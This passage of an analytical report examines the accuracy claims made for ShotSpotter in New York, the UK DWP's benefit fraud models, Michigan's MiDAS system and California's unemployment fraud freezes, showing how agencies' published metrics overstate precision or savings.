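|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given | not given |
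| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411 |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 16 |

The 427 hours are an estimate based on one officer per alert, and the total doubles if officers respond in pairs. It is only an estimate because the auditors had to match two databases by hand and the recorded closing time is not always when officers leave. The NYPD added that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, without overtime. The time is modest for a force of New York's size, equal to the work of two or three full-time officers, or about five if they respond in pairs.

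The 13% repeated in headlines is the figure for June alone. The New York City Comptroller's press release, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed* (2024), presents it as the finding for the whole audit. It is a fair middle value for the eight months, but it was the top of the range for 2023.

A longer record gives a similar result. Lawyers at Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization, obtained the full log through a freedom of information request and published an analysis at the end of 2024. Between March 2015 and August 2024, the system sent 75,266 alerts, and police confirmed 16.57% of them. The NYPD had kept this count since the pilot but had not published it.

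### A contract that rewarded extra alerts

ShotSpotter was passing its official test for most of this time. Since March 2022 the contract had required it to detect and locate 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, leaving out silenced and very small-calibre weapons. The NYPD and the company calculated the score like this:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

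The formula resembles recall, but it counts all alerts instead of only the correct ones, so each false alert raises the score. In Manhattan in July 2022, for example, the company sent 95 alerts and missed or dismissed 18 shootings, for a score of 84%. Another 67 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if firecrackers had caused all of them.

Counting unconfirmed alerts as correct raises the score considerably. In 2022 the company sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 213 shootings that police knew about, which gives a score of about 88%. If police confirmed a fifth of those alerts, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, then about 304 confirmed shootings had an alert and 213 did not, a recall of about 59%. Manhattan's confirmation rate may differ from the city's, but it is fairer to count only confirmed shootings, among both the alerts and the misses.

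When the company fell below 90% in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it owed nothing for false alerts. These terms gave reviewers, who had less than a minute to decide on each sound, a reason to send an alert when they were unsure.

The eight months sampled are too few to show whether reviewers acted on that incentive. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest score under the contract, yet it had the highest share of confirmed alerts in the sample. From January to June 2023, the company met the contract's standard in all five boroughs, and the confirmed share fell to its lowest. Over-alerting would produce this pattern, but so might more sensitive sensors. The company said it had moved and replaced some sensors in Harlem, where it had missed many shots.

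Both sides have since made this point less clear. The Comptroller's office said in 2025 that the contract had no penalties for false alerts. SoundThinking replied that it was "wholly incorrect" to say the contract lacked performance standards and penalties. The contract has penalties only for missed or misplaced shots. Two weeks later SoundThinking (2025) announced an average monthly "accuracy rate" of 94% for New York in 2024, citing the 90% its contract requires. Readers are unlikely to realize that this kind of score ignores false alerts.

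### Whether an unconfirmed alert is a false one

The NYPD's main answer to the audit was that a lack of evidence is "not definitive proof that no crime has occurred". This is logically correct, since revolvers do not eject casings, people pick casings up, and officers search in the dark. The department also said that later investigation may confirm a shooting, but it does not record when that happens.

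Comptroller Lander has been careless about the difference between unconfirmed and false alerts. In 2024 he spoke of officers "chasing down car backfires and construction noise", and a year later he described alerts as "false positives" nearly 87% of the time, though officers had classed only 5% as unfounded. BDS likewise calls the unconfirmed alerts "largely false".

Based on the June log, precision was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real. The 99.6% implied by the company is above that range. Even the lower limit is slightly uncertain, because 911 callers, like the microphones, can mistake fireworks for gunfire.

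The police argument depends on how often officers and callers produce evidence when a shot really was fired. If no false alert gets into the confirmed group, then

precision = share of alerts confirmed / share of real shootings that police confirm

| Share of real shootings that police confirm | Precision in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 14% | about 95% |

The system could reach its ceiling only if police got no evidence, not even a 911 call, from six of every seven real shootings. That is a large share, but it would be plausible if hardly anyone calls the police about gunfire.

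The company claims that more than 80% of gunfire goes unreported to 911, and Edgeworth opens its audit with a figure of 88% from the Brookings Institution. If only 12% of shootings prompted a call, the 89 confirmed shootings with a 911 call in June would imply about 740 real ones, and a precision near 79%. However, the Brookings study drew on ShotSpotter's own data, and treating alerts as gunfire makes a false alert look like a shooting that nobody reported. The same method would give about 90% unreported for New York's June log whether the other alerts were gunshots or firecrackers, so the Brookings figure is not evidence that those alerts were real gunfire.

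Holiday alerts provide better evidence. BDS found that alerts rise by 200% to 250% around the Fourth of July and by 175% to 375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that is confirmed drops. People do fire guns to celebrate, but if the extra alerts were real as often as usual, the confirmed share should stay about the same. Crowds may make evidence harder to find, though probably not by enough to explain the drop. Many holiday alerts are almost certainly fireworks. It is less clear how many alerts are false on ordinary nights. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, cited by BDS, found that 16% of alerts in Boston corresponded to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and similar noises, which would mean precision there was at most 84%.

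BDS argues that confirmation rates are low in so many cities that poor police work cannot be the cause. But casings may be hard to find in every city, which could also explain the low rates.

Several tests could narrow the range, and neither Edgeworth nor the Comptroller's auditors ran them:

- In a live-fire test, police shoot at known times and places. The share of shots that trigger an alert gives recall. If officers who don't know about the test then respond as usual, the share of cases in which they find the casings gives the missing number in the formula above.
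- Investigators could return in daylight to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts and search again for casings.
- The NYPD can already view street cameras near an alert. Checking 200 randomly chosen alerts that a camera covered would give precision for those places to within about seven percentage points.
- Emergency calls would be more useful if the log also recorded callers who reported fireworks at the same time and place.

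### What the alerts add to 911 calls

The NYPD defends the system more for its speed than for its precision, and the natural baseline for speed is the response to a 911 call. Publicly available data suggested that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster, but that comparison used 911 calls about all "critical" incidents, including burglaries and larcenies. When the auditors compared June's alerts with calls about outdoor gunfire, officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to respond to alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds to respond to calls, a gap of 1 minute 38 seconds.

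The NYPD objected that the true gap is larger because people hesitate before they call, which is probably right. But the auditors also started timing alerts late, after the company's 43 seconds of review. Timing both from the gunshot makes the gap 55 seconds plus however long callers wait. For alerts to have a five-minute advantage, callers would have to wait about four minutes on average.

ShotSpotter's best result in the audit is that 33 of June's 122 confirmed shootings had no 911 call, so police might not have learned of them otherwise. If June was typical, the city's current contract, worth about $21.8 million over three years, costs roughly $18,000 for each confirmed shooting that nobody reported to 911. Whether that is good value depends on how often police arriving sooner saves a life or solves a case, which the audit did not measure. BDS found that police recovered a firearm after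 fewer than 0.9% of alerts and made an arrest after 0.7%.

The department also suggested that the mere presence of responding officers deters crime, but conceded that the effect "is difficult to quantify", a problem PredPol's defenders also had.

### The renewal and the position in 2026

The New York City Comptroller made five recommendations. According to the press release, the NYPD rejected three, but the Comptroller's audit summary, *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), lists the NYPD as disagreeing with one and neither agreeing nor disagreeing with two.

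| Recommendation | NYPD response |
|---|---|
| Do not renew without a fuller evaluation | Disagreed |
| Adopt performance standards that take account of unconfirmed alerts | Neither |
| Publish alerts, confirmations, misses, staff time and response times | Neither |
| Hold the company to the 90% target | Agreed |
| Pay invoices within 30 days | Agreed |

The department said it was not feasible to evaluate the system before renewing the contract, which had almost six months left. It worried that if the data were published, people unfamiliar with it "could misinterpret the information". Its point about standards was stronger. It said that it was open to a new standard but that the auditors had not recommended one. The department agreed to enforce only one performance measure, the formula that rewards extra alerts.

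City contracts must be registered before they take effect, and in February 2025 Lander's office declined to register the renewal. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons: the package added an option for a fourth year that city rules did not allow, and the NYPD had not obtained the necessary legal approvals. The audit played no part, because the Comptroller can refuse registration only on procedural grounds. SoundThinking answered that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and had disproved the audit's statistics. But in the replies quoted in the audit, the police dispute what the counts mean and offer no different counts.

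The refusal delayed the contract by weeks at most. On 18 February the company announced a three-year renewal, and in March 2026 Clark said the city's budget plan for the next fiscal year left the contract "fully intact". In its 2026 policy, the NYPD repeats that the system shortens response times but gives no accuracy figure or confirmation rate.

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and is now revising a plan to test gunshot detection again (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). Phoenix recently renewed a $6 million contract for gunshot detection despite limited data showing that the technology is effective (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

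## Benefit fraud models at the UK Department for Work and Pensions

Caseworkers at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can check a benefit claim by asking the claimant for payslips, a tenancy agreement or proof of identity, so the department has fairly good ground truth for the claims its staff review. It has used success figures to justify two systems that choose claims for review. One figure, for housing benefit, came from a pilot and halved in live use. The other, for advance payments of Universal Credit, came from a well-designed comparison, but the department published only the ratio.

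### Housing benefit: from two in three to one in three

Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. The department built an algorithm to find claims at high risk of being paid wrongly, so that staff could review them. To justify using it on every housing benefit claimant, the department cited a pilot in which two out of three high-risk claims were being paid the wrong amount. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that after three years of live use, only one in three of the people reviewed was being paid the wrong amount, according to data the group obtained from the department.

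Big Brother Watch says that 200,000 people were wrongly flagged and that checking them cost about £4.4 million, or £22 each. Its post opens by claiming that hundreds of thousands of innocent people go through these reviews every year, which overstates the problem if the 200,000 covers all three years, as seems likely.

Both the pilot and live figures count a claim as a hit if the amount is wrong, so they include honest mistakes and the department's own errors as well as fraud. The reviews may still be worthwhile at a precision of one in three. If 200,000 correct claims were two-thirds of those reviewed, staff also found about 100,000 incorrect ones, at roughly £66 each. Whether that is good value depends on the size of the errors and on how many a random selection would have found, and the post covers neither. But the precision used to justify national use was twice what the algorithm then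 delivered.

The post appeared eleven days before a general election, when departments say little in public, and it includes no reply from DWP. It does not explain the drop, but several causes are plausible.

- **Fewer wrong payments in the national caseload.** Precision falls with the base rate, so a pilot in areas with many errors would flatter the algorithm. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The odds that a flag was right fell from 2 to 1 in the pilot to 1 to 2 in live use, a factor of four. With recall and the false positive rate unchanged, the odds of error in the caseload would have to fall by the same factor, for example from 30% of claims to just under 10%.
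- **A lower threshold.** If the pilot covered only the highest-scoring claims and councils later had to review more, they would have worked down the list to weaker cases.
- **Corrected claims.** A review fixes the error it finds. An algorithm that keeps choosing the same kinds of claim will increasingly choose ones that staff have already put right.
- **Different reviewers.** Staff in a pilot may search harder than staff with a full workload, especially if they know that the software has rated a claim high-risk. They may also count smaller errors.

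The last of these came up when MPs questioned the department about Targeted Case Review, a much larger programme for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It selects claims by simple rules or at random, not by machine learning. In 2024–25 reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they examined, against an expected 24%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, told a hearing in December 2025 that the 24% counted every error in the system, even a penny, while reviewers were looking for larger ones. He said the rate had since risen to about 28%. The hearing is recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). Taken literally, his answer means that 24% of randomly selected claims would also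 contain some error, so the programme's 20% is little evidence of how well it selects claims.

Couling also pointed out that the programme was 11% ahead of its savings target, at £581 million. The department calculates this figure by adding the past overpayments it expects to recover to an estimate of the future overpayments it has prevented, which depends on how long it assumes each error would have lasted. It changed those assumptions in 2023–24, and the National Audit Office notes that this made overpayments found from 2024–25 onwards worth more in savings, so the same error could count for more than it would have a year earlier.

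### How the advances model works

New claimants wait weeks for their first Universal Credit payment and can ask for a repayable advance. Fraudsters exploited these advances soon after the department let people apply online. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million.

Since May 2022 the department has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in these requests. It trained the model on past claims and their outcomes. The model gives each new request a score for the probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay.

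The department also sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. Caseworkers see these mixed with the requests the model referred, without scores, and do not know which are which.

This design is better than any that the police systems described above used routinely. If caseworkers knew that a request was high-risk, they might search harder for a reason to refuse it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Mixing in low-risk requests without telling caseworkers which are which prevents this. It also gives the department an estimate of what the model misses, which the Metropolitan Police lacks for its cameras.

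The headline result comes from a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which found the model "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than a randomised control group. The annex gives the ratio as 2.9.

### Three times what?

A ratio of three could describe an excellent model or a nearly useless one. If staff refuse 1% of randomly chosen requests, they refuse 3% of the ones the model flags, and 97 of every 100 people flagged get their money after an unnecessary check. If staff refuse 20% of random requests, they refuse 60% of flagged ones. The department must know both rates to have calculated the ratio, but the assessment does not include them.

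In a letter to the committee after the hearing, the department's permanent secretary, Schofield, wrote that over three years caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 requests the model identified, or about 2,300 a year (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The following table shows what different rates would mean, and each row fits both that number and a ratio of three.

| Refused in a random sample | Refused among flagged requests | Requests flagged per year | Flagged requests that staff approved |
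|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 77,000 | 74,000 |
| 5% | 15% | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 3,800 | 1,500 |

In the assessment, the department compared each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44, the group that made the most requests.

| Age | Likelihood of being flagged | Likelihood that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 35–44 | 1 | 1 |
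| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |

People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, but their row limits the share the model can have flagged overall. It cannot have flagged more than 100% of their requests, so it flagged at most 1 in 49, or 2%, of those from people aged 35 to 44. The other ratios imply that it flagged less than 4% of all requests, whatever the mix of ages. If it scored about as many requests a year as the department paid in 2024–25, which was 1.4 million, it flagged fewer than 56,000 a year, so the 77,000 in the first row of the earlier table is too high.

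The last row looks too optimistic. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances that year, or at most 7.5%. A 20% refusal rate in a random sample would be hard to reconcile with that estimate unless caseworkers refuse many requests that are not fraudulent. This is inference from partial figures, but it suggests that caseworkers approve most of the requests the model flags.

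### Why 2.9 cannot come from the method as described

According to the annex, the department combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", then divided the refusal rate among flagged requests by the refusal rate in the combined sample.

Let p_H be the share of high-risk requests that staff refuse, and p_L the share of low-risk ones. If half of the combined sample is high-risk, its refusal rate is the average of the two, and the ratio is

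p_H / ((p_H + p_L)/2) = 2 / (1 + p_L/p_H)

In a sample split equally between high-risk and low-risk requests, the refusal rate for high-risk requests cannot be more than twice the combined rate, so a ratio of 2.9 is impossible. The ratio reaches 2 only if staff refuse no low-risk requests. For example, if they refuse 30% of high-risk requests and none of the others, the combined refusal rate is 15%.

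The department must therefore have done something that a plain reading of the annex does not convey. The likeliest explanation is that its analysts reweighted the sample, counting each low-risk request more heavily to reflect how common such requests are. If s is the share of requests that the model flags, the refusal rate for all requests is

s·p_H + (1 − s)·p_L

and dividing p_H by this can give a ratio as high as 1/s, which is at least 25 when s is below 4%. Alternatively, "equal proportions" may mean that the analysts sampled the same fraction of each group, say one request in a hundred. The combined sample would then resemble the whole caseload without any reweighting. They may also have compared flagged requests with low-risk ones only, which gives nearly the same answer when flags are so rare. In each of these cases, 2.9 would be close to the model's lift over random selection, so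 the figure may well be sound. But a reader cannot reproduce it, and a mistake in the calculation would look the same from outside.

If 2.9 is the lift, the model finds less than 12% of the requests that staff would refuse if they reviewed everything. A random 4% of requests would include 4% of them, and the model flags less than 4% of requests, so its recall is less than 2.9 times 4%. The model would miss more than 88%, though the department's other controls may stop some. The department writes that it uses the low-risk sample to monitor these misses, but it gives no estimate of them in the assessment.

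### Refusals counted as fraud

The assessment refers to requests that a human decision maker "confirmed to be fraudulent". The annex defines a correct referral as any flagged request that a caseworker refuses to pay. A caseworker may refuse because they are confident that the request is fraudulent or because the claimant could not produce a document, and no court or investigator has to confirm the suspicion.

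Mistaken refusals affect the ratio less than the counts because caseworkers don't know the scores. If they mistakenly refuse the same share of genuine requests in both groups, the ratio moves closer to 1, so the model's true lift for fraud is higher than 2.9. But if the model tends to flag people who find it harder to prove their circumstances, such as recent arrivals without British documents, it will seem to find more fraud than it does.

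The department could test at little cost whether a refusal is good evidence of fraud. A refused claimant can ask again, and the department decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit. If many of the 7,000 refused requests came from people who later received the benefit under the same identity, a refusal is weak evidence of fraud. If hardly any did, the department would have much stronger evidence than it has now that the refused requests were fraudulent.

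### Savings of under £5 million

In his letter, Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years. The National Audit Office's figure is £4.4 million. That is about £630 for each rejected request, close to the average advance of £570. The saving may be somewhat overstated, because some genuine claimants who were refused may have reapplied and been paid.

The model's cost is unknown. DWP told the National Audit Office that it could not separate spending on the model from its wider spending on data analytics, which received £73 million of dedicated funding over the three years to March 2025. The head of the civil service's operations had set a general target of £3 returned for every £1 spent on countering fraud. DWP was exempt from that target but said it expected its fraud work to beat it. At a return of three to one, savings of £5 million would justify spending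 less than £1.7 million over three years to build, run and staff the model.

When the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked how the department knew that the model was value for money without an estimate of its cost, Schofield called the model "test and learn" and a small part of the department's controls. He compared its savings with the £25 billion of fraud and error that the department says it prevented or detected in a year. The comparison is a reasonable way to show the model's scale, but the £25 billion is an experimental estimate that includes the effect of applying ordinary eligibility rules. It mostly measures how much more benefits would cost if the department did not check who was entitled to them.

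The department makes a larger claim in the fairness assessment, that the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. The dates make this difficult to support. The 2020 audit figure amounts to roughly £67 million to £100 million a year. By 2021–22, before the model entered regular use, the department's estimate was already £20 million to £85 million, on a wider definition of fraud. For 2024–25 it was £0 to £60 million. The last two ranges overlap so much that fraud could have stayed at £40 million throughout. Schofield acknowledged that the department has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud and infers it from wider statistics. The claim isn't false, because the department says only that the model "contributed", but the model's direct savings of about £1.6 million a year are a small part of any fall of that size.

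The department still emphasizes the ratio. Four months after the letter, Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost. A spokesperson did not answer, but called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk". UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* had earlier reported that the department was spending about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, aiming to save £6.1 billion by 2030–31. That target covers far more than this model, which in July 2025 was still the only machine learning model the department had deployed at scale.

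### Who gets the unnecessary checks

As the age table shows, the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers were much less likely to refuse the older group. It flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but caseworkers refused flagged people from both groups at about the same rate. Flagged people whom staff approved typically waited one extra day for the money, and some also had to find additional evidence.

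The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and promised to retrain it. The department could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered optional questions about the others.

Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that the model flags pensioners because they cannot normally claim Universal Credit, though they can if their partner is younger. When an MP pointed out that the excess flagging started at age 45, he replied that some pensioners have much younger partners. That may explain some of the excess, but the department also found that the model flagged requests from couples less often than those from single people, which weakens his explanation.

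He also said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". He argued that fraudsters pretend to belong to protected groups, so a model that finds them will seem to target those groups. This explains why a fair model might flag one group more often, but not why its flags on that group would be wrong more often, as they are for older claimants.

The IMA, an outside body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the nationality question in August 2026 without further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports seeing evidence, some of it classified and so unpublished, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The gap of 2.27 is compatible with this finding, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it relies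 on other details that differ between the groups.

### What the department disclosed afterwards

In December 2025 the department published a record of the model under the government's transparency standard for algorithms. The record has the same title as the assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 fields, citing an exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hinder the prevention of crime. The withheld fields include the scale of use, the model's architecture, the quantity of data and how the department cleaned it. The performance field is public, but it contains only the claim of "around 3 times", again without the rates.

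Fraudsters could plausibly use some of the withheld details, such as which parts of a claim raise the score. A refusal rate seems much less useful to them, because knowing that staff refuse 10% or 50% of flagged requests does not help anyone avoid a flag. The case for withholding the number of flags is stronger, because that number would tell a fraudster how likely a request is to be checked, but the published age ratios already show that the model flags fewer than one request in 25.

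The Permanent Secretary sent Parliament the next assessment in a letter dated 10 July 2026, which the Public Accounts Committee published on 3 September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). It is the first assessment under the new name, and Trendall had reported in April that it would give details of the retraining.

A month after its publication, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023 and what proportion staff had upheld. Both numbers are needed to interpret the ratio. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is true in a narrow sense, since the advances model refers requests to caseworkers for review. The rest of the answer described other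 measures against fraud and gave neither number.

The department is testing another AI model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). These reviews already include some claims chosen at random, so the department should be able to measure the new model's precision against a proper baseline from the start.

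## Unemployment fraud detection in Michigan and California

With the UK's benefit model, a caseworker had to review a request for an advance before refusing it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and California's Employment Development Department (EDD) skipped that step for large numbers of unemployed people. They sent claimants they suspected of fraud a questionnaire or a request for documents, and treated many who did not answer as fraudsters. Thieves using stolen identities often don't reply, but genuine claimants may also fail to reply because they missed the message, found a job or couldn't get through on the phone.

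### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS applied fixed rules, not machine learning. It compared what claimants and employers had reported to the agency, and when the two differed it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If the claimant gave certain answers, or none within ten days, MiDAS issued a fraud finding. Until August 2015 it could do so without staff looking at the case.

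Both steps were error-prone. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly, so MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no pay. The questionnaires went to accounts on the agency's website that many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. Some learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty was four times the overpayment, in addition to repayment with interest.

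The system looked like a financial success. The fund holding the agency's income from penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to $69 million in little more than a year, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The agency did hold this money, but the fund's growth doesn't show whether the penalties were deserved, because wrongful penalties increase it too.

After claimants sued and members of Congress pressed for answers, the agency reviewed about 22,400 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement. It found no fraud in about 21,000 of them (93%), so by the agency's own count the precision of its fully automatic findings was 7%. Some of the claimants it cleared may still have been overpaid through honest mistakes. The 93% does not cover findings in which staff played some part, but many of those were wrong too. The usual estimate is that more than 40,000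 people were falsely accused in the two years.

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

### The California freeze

In the first two months of the pandemic, an average of 500,000 Californians a week applied for unemployment benefits, compared with about 40,000 normally. The federal government also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their claims. Because the program backdated payments, the first payment on a fraudulent claim could be several thousand dollars, and criminals applied in large numbers with stolen identities.

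From October 2020, EDD required new online applicants to prove their identity through the company ID.me, whose facial recognition software compares a person's photo or video with their identity document. In December, EDD hired Pondera, owned by Thomson Reuters, to score claims filed before it began using ID.me. Pondera's software looked for warning signs such as many claims sharing a home address, email address or internet connection, and EDD describes it mostly in terms of rules and filters.

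According to a February 2022 budget brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser, the review marked 1.1 million of nearly 10 million claims as potentially fraudulent. EDD stopped paying them without warning the claimants, who had to prove their identity through ID.me or lose the claim permanently. At least 600,000 of the flagged claims proved genuine, so the precision of the flags was at most 45%. Genuine claimants went several weeks without money.

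In its reply to a state audit, EDD (2021) gave a different figure for the size of the freeze, writing that it had stopped payment on 1.4 million of 9.7 million claims, including more than 150,000 for reasons other than identity. That count would raise the upper limit on precision to 57%.

Neither limit means that the remaining claims were fraudulent. A few weeks after the freeze, the Pacific Coast Business Times reported what had become of the claimants:

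| Status in early 2021 | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claimant verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Claimant never opened the email asking them to | 454,000 |
| Claimant gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Claimant had started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

Only 7% of these claims were known or suspected frauds at that point, and 45% belonged to people who had not opened an email. The number of verified claimants later rose from 409,000 to at least 600,000. If the two counts cover the same claims, about a third of the people who had not verified their identity by early 2021 were genuine claimants.

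EDD nevertheless reports large savings from the software. Since January 2023, state law has required EDD to assess its anti-fraud tools every year. The first *Fraud Tools Assessment* credits the Thomson Reuters tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, worth $6.1 billion, although EDD had the tool for only the last month of that year. The total almost certainly includes people who never replied, whichever figure for the size of the freeze is right.

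The same document explains that a proper test would compare the tool's flags with EDD's final decision on each claim and sort them into correct and incorrect predictions, but it does not publish the result. Instead, it has a checklist of eight features, including street-level maps of claimants' addresses, with a "yes" beside each. The law lets EDD withhold details that could help fraudsters, but they would learn little from the share of flags that were correct.

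### Unopened mail and 3.4 million denials

EDD had long treated paperwork problems as signs of possible fraud. When its automatic checks could not confirm an applicant's identity, staff asked for more documents by post. This happened with about 40% of applications, sometimes because the applicant gave a middle initial but their driving licence showed the full middle name. A team the governor appointed in July 2020 to fix delays in processing claims found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, a precision of 0.2%.

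By then EDD could not keep up with the replies. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) cites the team's estimate that each field office held 450 pounds of unopened mail. Fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. In the same period EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because claimants had not responded to its requests for information.

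About 200,000 of these people appealed, and 78% won. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 78% can't be applied directly to all 3.4 million. EDD has also objected to the use of appeal results in general, arguing in a letter printed by the California State Auditor (2023) that claimants often win by supplying new information and that federal statistics count a reduced penalty as a reversal. The first argument is weak for the disqualified claims, because some of the missing information may have been in EDD's mailbags.

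Lawmakers did not know the scale of this. They had ordered EDD to report each week how many workers it found ineligible, and by 30 June 2021 it had reported 705,000. When the Legislative Analyst's Office asked why the 3.4 million were missing, EDD said it had taken "found ineligible" to mean people who failed the eligibility rules, not those who failed procedural ones. The 705,000 may be correct by that definition, but it left out most of the people who had been turned away.

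Many of the missing people seem to be counted in EDD's fraud statistics instead. The first *Fraud Tools Assessment* lists 2.2 million claims stopped in 2020 through "internal identity verification" as $21.1 billion of fraud mitigated. EDD does not say how many of these claims it had disqualified for missing documents, but those disqualifications came from the same process, so the overlap is probably large. A claim stopped because the claimant did not answer a letter could therefore be counted as prevented fraud but not as a denial.

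### How much fraud there was in regular benefits

California estimated that fraudsters took about $20 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits, $18.7 billion of it from the federal program for the self-employed and $1.3 billion from the state's regular program. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the $1.3 billion figure was probably much too high, because EDD counted a regular claim as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. Many of these workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply. Others may have given up after trying and failing to submit documents.

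The office suggested that the true amount might be as little as $100 million out of $35 billion, based on the findings of the governor's team. The team's rate of one fraud in 500 depends on how well staff recognized fraud, so $100 million is too low if reviewers missed many stolen identities.

The $100 million estimate is almost certainly too low to cover every kind of fraud. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) reports that EDD recorded $116.8 million in overpayments due to fraud in 2019, when it paid out only $4.9 billion. Before the pandemic, people usually committed fraud by continuing to claim benefits after starting a new job, so the $100 million is more plausible as an estimate of identity theft only. EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) gives a mid-2021 count of $521 million for the regular program. The true amount may lie anywhere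 between these estimates, and nobody can narrow the range without investigating a random sample of the people who never answered.

### From $7 billion to $125 billion

California's prevented-loss figure grew quickly. On 11 January 2021, EDD told the State Auditor that it had stopped 1.6 million potentially fraudulent claims and prevented $7 billion in losses. According to its published calculation, the average claimant drew $282.39 a week for 16.1 weeks, plus a $600 federal supplement in a third of those weeks, or about $7,800 in total. EDD used this average to value all the suspicious claims at $17.4 billion, then subtracted the $10.4 billion it had already paid on some of them.

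The auditor preferred an estimate of $12.8 billion, which could be compared directly with the $10.4 billion paid out, and EDD agreed to it. But the same month, EDD published a fact sheet, *Fraud by the Numbers*, that put the amount prevented at "up to $60 billion" without showing a calculation. ID.me itself estimated at the time that it had blocked about 30% of new claims in California, worth up to $9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021).

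That October EDD's director told lawmakers that the new identity software and other measures had stopped an estimated $120 billion in fraud attempts, as CBS News reported. By June 2022 the sum was $125 billion. The state has since attributed it to different things:

- California Governor's Office's *EDD Recovers $1.1 Billion in Unemployment Insurance Funds* (2022) credits ID.me and Thomson Reuters together.
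- A letter to Congress from the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2023), signed by EDD's director, credits the state's new anti-fraud measures in general.
- EDD's *Our Response to Fraud*, a web page that was still online in 2026, credits ID.me alone.

None of the three explains how the $125 billion was calculated. The annual assessments, which are meant to show lawmakers what the tools achieve, do not mention the figure. The first assessment's total for 2020 to 2022 is about $43 billion. That total is supposed to include ID.me, but it equals the sum of the amounts for EDD's other tools. In August 2023, six months after giving Congress the $125 billion figure, EDD told the State Auditor that it had prevented nearly $43.4 billion.

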